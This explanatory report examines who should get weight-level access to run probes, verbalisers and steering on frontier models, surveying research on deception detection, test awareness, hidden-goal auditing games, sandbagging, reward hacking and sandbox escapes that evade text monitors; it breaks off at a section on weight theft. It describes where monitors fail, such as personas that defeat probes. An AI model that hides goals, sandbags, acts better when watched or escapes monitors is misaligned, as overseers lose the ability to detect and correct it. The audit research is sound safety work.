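# Who should have weight-level access to run internal-state monitors on frontier AI models

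## What is an internal-state monitor, and what access does it need?

An internal-state monitor is a tool that reads the numbers an AI model computes while it works and uses them to detect something about the model's behaviour, such as deception or misuse. Most tests of AI models use only the text a model writes. The internal numbers exist only on the machines where the model runs. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI control those machines for the most capable ("frontier") models, so they decide who besides their own staff may run a monitor. Outside evaluators want more of this access, and in the autumn of 2026 both companies agreed to host some of them.

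An auditor might have two weeks with an unreleased model that behaves well in every test. A few transcripts, though, include remarks that the scenario looks artificial, and the auditor suspects that the model recognises tests more often than the transcripts show. The auditor asks to run its own deception probe, a small classifier that scores a model's internal state. The developer could refuse, run the probe itself and report the scores, let the auditor's staff run it on the developer's machines, or send the auditor a copy of the model.

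Apollo Research, a company that tests frontier models for deception, published *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* in May 2026. The paper proposes that evaluators get access to a model's internal states by default wherever there is reason to suspect that the model recognises tests. It also proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they do not need it. Apollo pointed to Anthropic's work on its model Claude Mythos Preview, where tools that examined the model's internal states found unwritten awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%. Developers worry that the same access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Apollo accepts that this calls for protected facilities, but leaves their technical details to be worked out.

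### Weights, activations and layers

A language model calculates its output using weights, which are numbers it learned in training. A large model has billions of weights, and they stay fixed while people use it. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its own weights to compute an adjustment from this list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the adjustment to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model widely used in research, has 32 layers and uses a list of 4,096 numbers for each token.

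The intermediate lists are the model's activations, or internal states. Papers often call the running list the "residual stream". A new text produces new activations from the same weights. Someone who has the weights can compute the activations for any text and can alter the model, while someone who has only the activations for a few hundred texts cannot run the model on another text. Most compromises between developers and outsiders depend on this difference. An ordinary commercial interface provides neither weights nor activations. The developer's machines compute the activations for each request and send back only the reply.

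### How a linear probe works

Probes are the simplest and most common internal-state monitors. To build one, researchers first collect labelled examples of the behaviour they want to detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used Gemma 2 9B, a model whose weights anyone may download. It paired the same factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. Because the statement is the same, a difference in the activations should come from the instruction rather than the topic. Another method is to let the model answer freely and have a judge label the answers. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), GPT-4o labelled each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous.

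Next, the maker runs every example through the model and records the activations at one layer. *Subspace Selection* used layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, giving one list of numbers, h, per response. It then rescaled each entry of h to have mean zero and variance one across the training examples, which stops entries with naturally large values from dominating.

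The fitting step looks for a list w, of the same length as h, and a single number b. The probe's score for a text is

s = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The term w·h is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, the standard fitting method, chooses w and b to minimise the sum of −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)] over all examples, where y is the label. It usually adds a penalty on large entries in w to keep the probe from simply memorising its examples. Once the activations exist, fitting takes seconds to minutes on an ordinary computer.

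Suppose h had three entries instead of 4,096, and fitting gave w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. A new answer produces h = (2, −1, 0.5), so w·h = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Adding b gives 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73. Another answer produces h = (0.4, 1, 0.5), so w·h = 0.1, the sum with b is −0.4, and the score is about 0.40. With a threshold of 0.7, the probe flags only the first answer, and with a threshold of 0.8 it flags neither. The score of 0.73 can be read as a 73% chance that the model is lying only if someone has checked the probe's scores against known cases of the same kind.

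How well a monitor works depends heavily on its alarm threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979, which is the chance that a deceptive case scores above a harmless one. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raise a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught 18.9%, and a service with a million harmless turns a day would still produce 10,000 false alarms a day. A developer and an auditor could therefore agree on the exact values of w and b and still disagree about whether the monitor works.

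The labelled examples matter at least as much, because fitting finds whatever separates the two sets. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested its probes on ten datasets with different types of deception, and argues for several targeted probes over one general detector. Whoever builds a probe also has to check what it has picked up. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, wanted to detect reward hacking, in which a model games its score without doing the task. Its researchers took the average activations for two sets of simple code examples and subtracted one from the other, which gives a direction that can serve as w without any regression. They then searched internet text for the passages that scored highest along that direction, and one described computer makers who tune a machine to do well on a speed test. This is some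 evidence that the direction represents reward hacking, but the check required running a great deal of unrelated text through the model, so an auditor who receives one batch of activations could not repeat it.

### Verbalisers and steering

An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in English. It may reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only what its maker chose beforehand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents the best-known design, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short text. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to compute the original activation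 from it. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original, and the finished versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions helped to explain why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, and the team then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

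Verbalisers also produce false details, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations, and a text can be good enough to rebuild an activation without describing it correctly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises this objection to reports that a model believes it is being tested. The activation might encode only the odd formatting of test prompts, and the published checks do not rule this out. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Slava Chalnev that supports this objection. Descriptions from a similar tool picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet plain linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. For now, it seems safest to use verbalisers to raise suspicions and other methods to test those suspicions.

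Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues demonstrated it on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The verbaliser's description of the activations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and took the difference, Δ. At the line break they replaced the activation h with h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength of the push. The model then abandoned "rabbit" about half the time, mostly for "mouse" or "house". Evaluators want to use steering to suppress the internal signals that go with recognising a test. Apollo Research recounts that when Anthropic did this, it found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo therefore asks developers for "steerable endpoints", connections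 through which an outside evaluator can do the same. This requires permission to write to the running model as well as read from it.

### The ladder of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full case for letting auditors see inside models. At the time, outside auditors of leading models could do little more than send prompts and read replies. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors cannot cover the range of possible prompts this way, and that a developer who knows the test can fix the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. One of their examples is an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. Prompting can reveal cases of pandering but cannot rule it out. If a classifier cannot tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, however, the model has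 much less information it could use to pander. This argument is sound but limited, because a different classifier might still find that information, and Casper and colleagues themselves call such methods imperfect.

Casper and colleagues also established much of the vocabulary. Black-box access covers prompts and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives full access to the system. They use "de facto white-box" access for cases where an auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model, such as documentation, training data, code and the results of internal tests. Someone building a probe needs a fair amount of this information. It helps to know which layers the developer's own staff found useful, what data they used to fit their probes, and whether the version under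 test is the one that will be sold.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts both fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data and a limited view of activations as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box and de facto white-box access. An evaluator announced as having "grey-box access" may or may not be able to run a probe, so it is more useful to list what the evaluator gets.

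| What the evaluator gets | What it can monitor |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model's visible behaviour. It can also replay transcripts through a different, open model and probe that one. |
| Word probabilities | How strongly the model favoured each word, and how near it came to writing another. |
| Raw chain of thought | The unedited reasoning that the model writes before its answer. |
| Monitor scores | The results of the developer's own probe. The evaluator can test it on new texts but cannot refit it. |
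| Activations | Whatever its own probes detect, or a ready-made verbaliser describes. Steering becomes possible if it may also write activations. |
| Gradients and fine-tuning | All of the above, plus whether further training brings out hidden abilities or defeats the monitor. Gradients show how the output would shift if an internal number changed. |
| Custody of the weights | Anything, with any tool, at any time, without the developer's knowledge. |

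The rungs do not always come in this order. For example, an evaluator may have activations without the raw chain of thought. *AgentDecept* used the replay method in the top row, with transcripts from Google's Gemini but no access to its weights. It fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed layer 27 of that model to get the detection rates above. The probe measured GLM's processing of Gemini's text, so this method cannot recover anything Gemini represented internally that left no trace in the transcript. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues formally that inside access can beat a good reader of transcripts only in such cases, for instance when training has given a model a secret that its input does not reveal.

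The importance of custody is easiest to see with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained verbalisers for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and tested whether their descriptions revealed such things as an essay writer's native language. This needed nobody's permission because the weights could be downloaded. The same project on a closed model would require the developer's full cooperation, since both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model. For the same reason, a developer that gave an auditor a finished verbaliser would be handing over something close to the model itself, whereas a finished linear probe is only a list of a few thousand numbers.

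### Why a probe belongs to one model

A probe's list w is meaningful only for the model whose activations produced it. Entry 1,207 of h in one model is unrelated to entry 1,207 in another, and if the lists differ in length, w·h is undefined. The best layer also varies between models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced a known deception probe at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. Applying the recipe to two Qwen models required a new search over layers and instructions, which led to layer 47 for one and layer 20 for the other. Researchers can reuse the recipe and the labelled texts on a new model, but they have to refit the probe.

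It is less clear how well a verbaliser works after a developer updates its model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a verbaliser still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model. Among the four models they tried, reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers a harder case, in which models had been fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. A verbaliser that had not been retrained named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text, which is useful because an auditor can read many positions. But these results may not carry over to frontier models, because the changes and the models tested were fairly small, frontier developers retrain on a much larger scale, and reconstruction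 suffered most in the largest model.

An auditor therefore cannot fit a probe once and rely on it for years. After each substantial update, the auditor needs renewed access, at least to check the old probe against fresh labelled examples and often to refit it. Similarly, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audit findings in general should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change.

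### Five rights and five possible holders

Access for a monitor includes at least five rights: to design the monitor, run it, read its results, publish them, and act on them. People often argue about access as though it were a single permission, but these rights can be split among several parties. For example, an auditor could write a probe that the developer runs, and a regulator could receive the scores.

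A November 2026 agreement between OpenAI and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, shows how an outside group can hold some of these rights without others, although it concerns tests of behaviour and not probes. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff may bring some of their own tools, so they hold part of the right to design. They work on OpenAI's premises and devices, and OpenAI decides whether to grant access beyond what the agreement lists. They may read raw chains of thought, including those of at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI may request redactions from the rest of the report, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version. The published terms include no power to delay or stop a release.

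Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI divides the rights differently. Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to OpenAI's announcement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, remarked that this looks a lot like contract work.

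Each right loses value without the others. An auditor who reads scores from the developer's probe depends on the developer's choice of examples and threshold. An auditor who designs a probe but does not run it has to trust that it ran on the right model, unless special hardware can prove it. The right to publish gets the most attention. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, demands full editorial control for evaluators who work inside developers. The right to act gets less attention, although Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

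The candidates for these rights are:

- The developer, which holds all five unless it gives some away or the law takes them. Anthropic's own staff ran the probes and the verbaliser on Claude Mythos Preview.
- Evaluators that the developer hosts. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.
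- Licensed private auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme, access in proportion to the confidence that an audit is meant to provide, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation.
- Public authorities, which could run monitors themselves or tell others to. Some already test models before release, but often briefly: Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.
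- Independent researchers, in universities and small laboratories. They have custody of every open-weight model they care to download, and much of the published work on probes comes from them, but with closed models they usually have only the outputs.

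## How much does inside access add to what an outsider can find?

Inside access helps a great deal with some audits and hardly at all with others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by giving simulated auditors varying amounts of three resources: access to the model, data (the number of queries they could make) and computing power (the size of the detector they could train). For each combination, they trained a small neural network to carry out the audit and scored it on cases it had not seen. They then looked for combinations that scored equally well, to see whether an auditor could make up for less access with more data, or the reverse.

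Their scale of access starts with the model's output, then adds its raw score or word probabilities, and then its layers one at a time, beginning at the output end. In their lie detection results, the "first hidden layer" an auditor gets is therefore one of the model's last, 97% of the way through the network. This is easy to misread because most papers number layers from the input.

### Fairness, manipulation and lies

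A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and had an auditor estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller detectors, and a larger detector cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

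Access mattered far more when the auditor had to catch a cheating developer. In this test, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision at about the same level of confidence. An auditor who saw only the decisions had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of data and computing power. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05, which brought the AUROC to only about 0.69. It seems clear that outputs alone can be worthless for catching this kind of cheating, but the 1,500 models tested were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so it is hard to say how well inside access would expose the same trick on a frontier model.

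For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (weights). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model's instructions told it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had orders to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise got right. The detector saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions. The average AUROC was as follows:

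| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One layer, near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A detector with access to one layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a detector 25 times as large added at most 0.035. The results varied a lot by model. The detector scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral from the reply text alone, so full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. On Mistral, extra data could also make up for missing layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could easily be wrong for another.

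These figures probably overstate what inside access would add for a competent auditor. The text-only detector received only a compressed count of the word pieces in the question and answer, which is little help in deciding whether a statement is true. The lies were wrong answers to factual questions, so a good language model given the same text could have checked the facts. The activations may also carry traces of the instruction to deceive, which the detector reading them was not supposed to see. Goyal and colleagues raise this second problem.

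An exchange rate between queries and activations is still useful in negotiations. A developer that refuses to share activations can reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead. But more queries would not help at all if the auditor sees only decisions and suspects the developer of replacing the model's answers.

### Auditing games

The detectors in these experiments were built using labelled examples of a known fault. Auditors often have no such examples and no clear idea of what fault to look for. To study that situation, researchers run auditing games, in which one group trains a fault into a model and another group tries to find it. In 2025 Anthropic had four teams examine a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts through an ordinary interface, did not,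 as Goyal and colleagues recount. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, though, so the game doesn't show how much each contributed. A team might find such a fault by reading the training data, without looking at activations. The game's evidence against black-box auditing also comes from only one team's failure.

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a game in which it tried ten methods for detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

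Sheshadri and colleagues' own benchmark suggests the opposite. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

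With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any internal information. In this tool, a second model wrote many different openings, the target model continued them as raw text, and the agent read the results. The second- and third-best tools were also black-box. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easiest group of models, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, these tools lowered average success by between three and four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did worst, at 22.3%, as the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

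Individual cases varied more than the averages suggest. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 with an activation oracle, a verbaliser that answers questions about activations. But it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs by prefilling, which means forcing the model to start its reply with words the auditor chose. Another group praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed them and treated other users normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behaviour, but it succeeded in nearly every run when it had the model write the user's side of the conversation.

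Inside access may be more useful than this result suggests. Except for steering, the internal tools ran on 50 fixed, generic prompts, so the agent could not use them to investigate anything suspicious it noticed. None of the tools was a probe trained to detect a particular fault. The agent also made poor use of good evidence. When one tool found features related to the format of competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human expert might have done better. Finally, prefilling and raw text completion require more than a chat window, and developers do not always allow them. Still, *AuditBench* gives auditors good reason to ask for flexible prompting first, since it is much less sensitive than access to activations and may well reveal more.

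*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on models in which researchers had planted biases. With black-box tools such as prompting, the agent tended to succeed more often when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). This suggests that inside access matters most when a model does not write down why it acts as it does.

### Models that recognise tests

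A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research faced this problem when it tested two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Ivanov quotes this account in *igor ivanov's shortform* from Anthropic's system card (its published report on the model). He guesses that Apollo had no inside access, but the passage does not show whether he is right.

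Auditors cannot just ask a model whether it thinks it is being tested, because the question hints that it might be. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) makes this point and reports that linear probes can detect this awareness in a model's activations.

The figures that Apollo cites on unwritten awareness in Claude Mythos Preview come from a count of turns in Anthropic's behavioural audits. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the system card, gives the full breakdown:

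| Share of turns | What the probes, verbaliser and text showed |
|---|---|
| 83.0% | No awareness |
| 9.4% | Ambiguous internal signs |
| 6.5% | Awareness inside the model, but not in its text |
| 0.8% | Awareness in the text only |
| 0.3% | Awareness in both |

The model wrote about being in a test in 1.1% of turns, and the internal tools clearly detected this awareness in only about a quarter of those. This complicates the case for inside access. If the tools miss most cases where the model openly says it recognises a test, the true rate of unwritten awareness could be far above the measured 6.5%. But some of that 6.5% may be false alarms set off by odd formatting. Apollo Research notes that Anthropic, in a separate analysis with natural language autoencoders, found signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time. Some awareness seems to go unwritten, but nobody has a reliable figure for how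 much.

Awareness of being tested matters mainly if it changes behaviour, and there is direct evidence that o3, an older OpenAI model, behaved better when it thought about tests. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's written reasoning and counted its covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. The experiment required permission to read and edit the chain of thought but no access to activations, so it supports a level of access well below what a probe needs. The corresponding evidence for activations is Anthropic's steering work, for which Apollo gives no figures.

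In their May 2026 proposal, Apollo and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, call for outside evaluators to have at least the raw chain of thought, activations, versions of the model with weaker safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act already lists activations and gradients among what a developer's in-house evaluators should have where appropriate. Apollo and AVERI suggest extending this to outsiders by requiring parity with the developer's own testers. Regulators would then not have to decide in advance which methods work, but a developer that did little internal testing would have to give outsiders very little access. Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in wider access.

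The case for monitoring models' internal states is stronger if their words and actions become less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for AISI, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while models AISI had tested earlier managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. As models become able to solve harder problems this way, their written reasoning need not reveal as much.

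AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The results show that newer models get past this kind of text monitor more often, but not whether a probe would have caught the escapes.

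### Can a probe beat a good text monitor?

Most developers who monitor AI agents have a second AI model read the agent's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A probe needs to improve on that to justify the trouble of getting access. Avi Parrack, Carlo Attubato and Stefan Heimersheim measured the "black-to-white" boost, or how much better a deception detector does when it can also use activations. Goyal and colleagues report that the white-box probes in that test did only weakly better.

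Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) present stronger evidence for probes in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood the model should recognise, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. They trained probes on activations from six layers of several open models, the largest of which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. They then tested the probes on agents that had an innocent main task and, in some runs, were also told to secretly carry out a harmful or unrelated task.

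The method requires running the model on added text, so an evaluator who only receives a file of recorded activations could not use it. After each step, the researchers added a question to the conversation, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They ran the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then compared the probe's scores. This comparison removes some of the influence of the particular conversation on the score.

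On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of such secret tasks, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These gaps are small but grow at strict alarm thresholds. At thresholds where 1% of harmless steps raise a false alarm, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model.

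The text monitors could not read the agent's reasoning, because Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted to prepare for a future in which that reasoning reveals less. Monitors based on commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse than those based on open models because the providers blocked many of the requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the thresholds on the same test data they used for scoring, which tends to inflate every detector's results. So probes can beat a fairly good monitor that sees only actions, but it is less certain that they beat the best available model when it can read the full reasoning.

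Goodfire reports that its reward-hacking probes caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed. This is encouraging, but Goodfire sells tools for this kind of work, and true cases were unusually common in its tests. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, whereas an auditor looking for a rare form of deception might have only a handful of real examples among thousands of runs. Probes do cost much less to run, which matters most for monitoring models in live use.

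Debates about access should give more attention to a simpler method than probing, which is to ask a model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probability of an admission with that of a denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on eight models with hidden goals and found a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most elaborate probe. Anyone with access to word probabilities could run this check. It did less well than the best probes at catching agents with secret tasks, so it is not a general substitute for them. But an evaluator who has been refused activations should certainly ask for word probabilities.

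### Does the monitor need the audited model's own computations?

Probing an open model on the audited model's transcripts can work only if the text contains the evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues constructed a case where it does not, using two models that each denied having a particular hidden goal, though one of them did have it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts contained nothing that distinguished the lie from the honest answer, but a probe on each model's own activations told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

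The model's original computations add much less when the behaviour leaves traces in the text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was given stories from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Some prompts included a hint about the answer the user wanted, and the monitor had to detect whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

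One version of the monitor used the model's activations from the original conversation. The others used activations from the same model as it processed an altered copy, which either paraphrased the question, packed the whole exchange into a single message, or added an instruction saying that this was a replay. Depending on the model, the monitor's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 with the original activations, 0.95 to 0.97 with the single-message copy, and 0.87 to 0.91 with the paraphrase. Across all the experiments, the original activations beat the best substitute by at most 0.014.

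The advantage was often larger in cases where paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint made a difference. These seem to be borderline cases, where small changes in wording decide the outcome. A baseline that used only the model's relative confidence in its two possible answers did well overall, but its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest. An auditor who cares about borderline behaviour therefore has more reason to want the original computations than the averages suggest.

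The auditor would need access to the audited model itself in all of these set-ups, because every altered copy still ran through it. But the auditor may not need a recording of the activations from when the model acted. Oldfield and colleagues found that replaying the exact text gave nearly the same results as using the live computation. A developer could therefore keep transcripts, which take up far less space than activations, and let an auditor recompute the activations later on the same version of the model.

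The evidence on whether text can fully replace activations is mixed. Oldfield and colleagues cite recent studies in which methods that used activations did not consistently outperform methods that used only text. Their own experiments used one-word answers with no written reasoning, so the results may not apply well to agents that work for hours.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

An auditor rarely has examples of the exact lie a new model might tell. Liars' Bench found that existing detectors consistently failed on some kinds of lie, especially those that the transcript alone does not reveal. This is a problem for the argument for inside access, because inside access should help most with those lies.

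Goyal and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they trained probes on lies that models told under instruction and tested them on three other kinds. In these, the model denied knowing something because the user had stated a harmful purpose, deliberately chose a wrong answer for the same reason, or contradicted its usual description of itself. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new kinds. On the deliberately wrong answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

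More training data did not fix this, and beyond about 560 transcripts it made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. On the wrong choices, performance peaked when the probe had word probabilities, then fell as it received activations from the model's layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that activations contain a lot of detail specific to the training lies, which a probe learns along with whatever is common to lying. If so, giving a probe access to more of the model also gives it more irrelevant detail to learn.

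The FIBS results suggest that broader training data can solve part of the problem. The transcripts in that dataset come from 28 sources, and the probes were still improving when the researchers had used all of them. The probes also worked on falsehoods quite unlike the training examples. When Chinese models gave false answers to politically sensitive questions, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. An earlier study by Alan Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same models and one of their own, and their probes scored above 0.90 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last.

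The FIBS transcripts are public, but a probe works only on the model it was fitted to, so an evaluator would have to run a large share of the transcripts through the developer's model to fit a new probe. An access agreement that lets the evaluator read activations is therefore of limited use unless it also provides enough computing time on the developer's machines to do this.

### False alarms and clean results

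Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote Bird Labs, an invented cloud company, to business customers who asked about renting computer chips. The model denied this goal when anyone asked. For users of the free service, it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, with false alarms on 2% of honest ones. It caught only 2% of the same denials to free users, no more than its false alarm rate. One explanation is that the model takes on a different persona for free users, which does not represent itself as having the goal.

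Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has such a goal, and uses the probe to check one denial. If the probe performs as it did with business customers, an alarm raises the chance to about 71%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.3%. If the auditor has a free account, either result leaves it at 5%. The probe, the model and the denial are the same in both cases, and the auditor cannot tell from the score which case applies. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that this limits the use of probes in audits before release, because a probe may find nothing if a harmful persona is not active during the test.

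The probe's AUROC of only 0.63 on one model points to a similar problem. That model had been trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose and to deny doing so. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the researchers put an example of the bad behaviour into the conversation. The model apparently did not represent its denial as false until the conversation contained that evidence. An auditor can therefore confront the model with its own past behaviour before asking about it, but only after finding some of that behaviour by other means.

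The number of false alarms also depends on how much the auditor already suspects. In BashArena's long episodes, general questions about misbehaviour produced too many false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues got good results there by asking specifically about a hidden side task, which the agents did have. An auditor who did not know what kind of misconduct to expect would have to choose between a vaguer question with more false alarms and a series of specific questions that might all fail to cover the actual misconduct.

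A clean result is stronger evidence if the auditor has first shown that the probe can detect the fault in that model. One way to show this is to train a hidden goal into a copy of the model and measure how often the probe detects it across different users, tasks and personas. But a goal that researchers plant with a little extra training may be easier to detect than one that develops over the whole course of training, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge of their own models. This test also requires fine-tuning the model, so an evaluator who is only allowed to read its internal states would have to rely on the developer to run it.

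## What could leak or be stolen if outsiders get this access?

Letting outsiders run monitors with weight-level access could expose the weights, the methods used to build the model, users' private conversations, and how the monitors work. These losses differ in who would gain and whether anyone could undo them, and precautions against one may do little to prevent another.

### The weights

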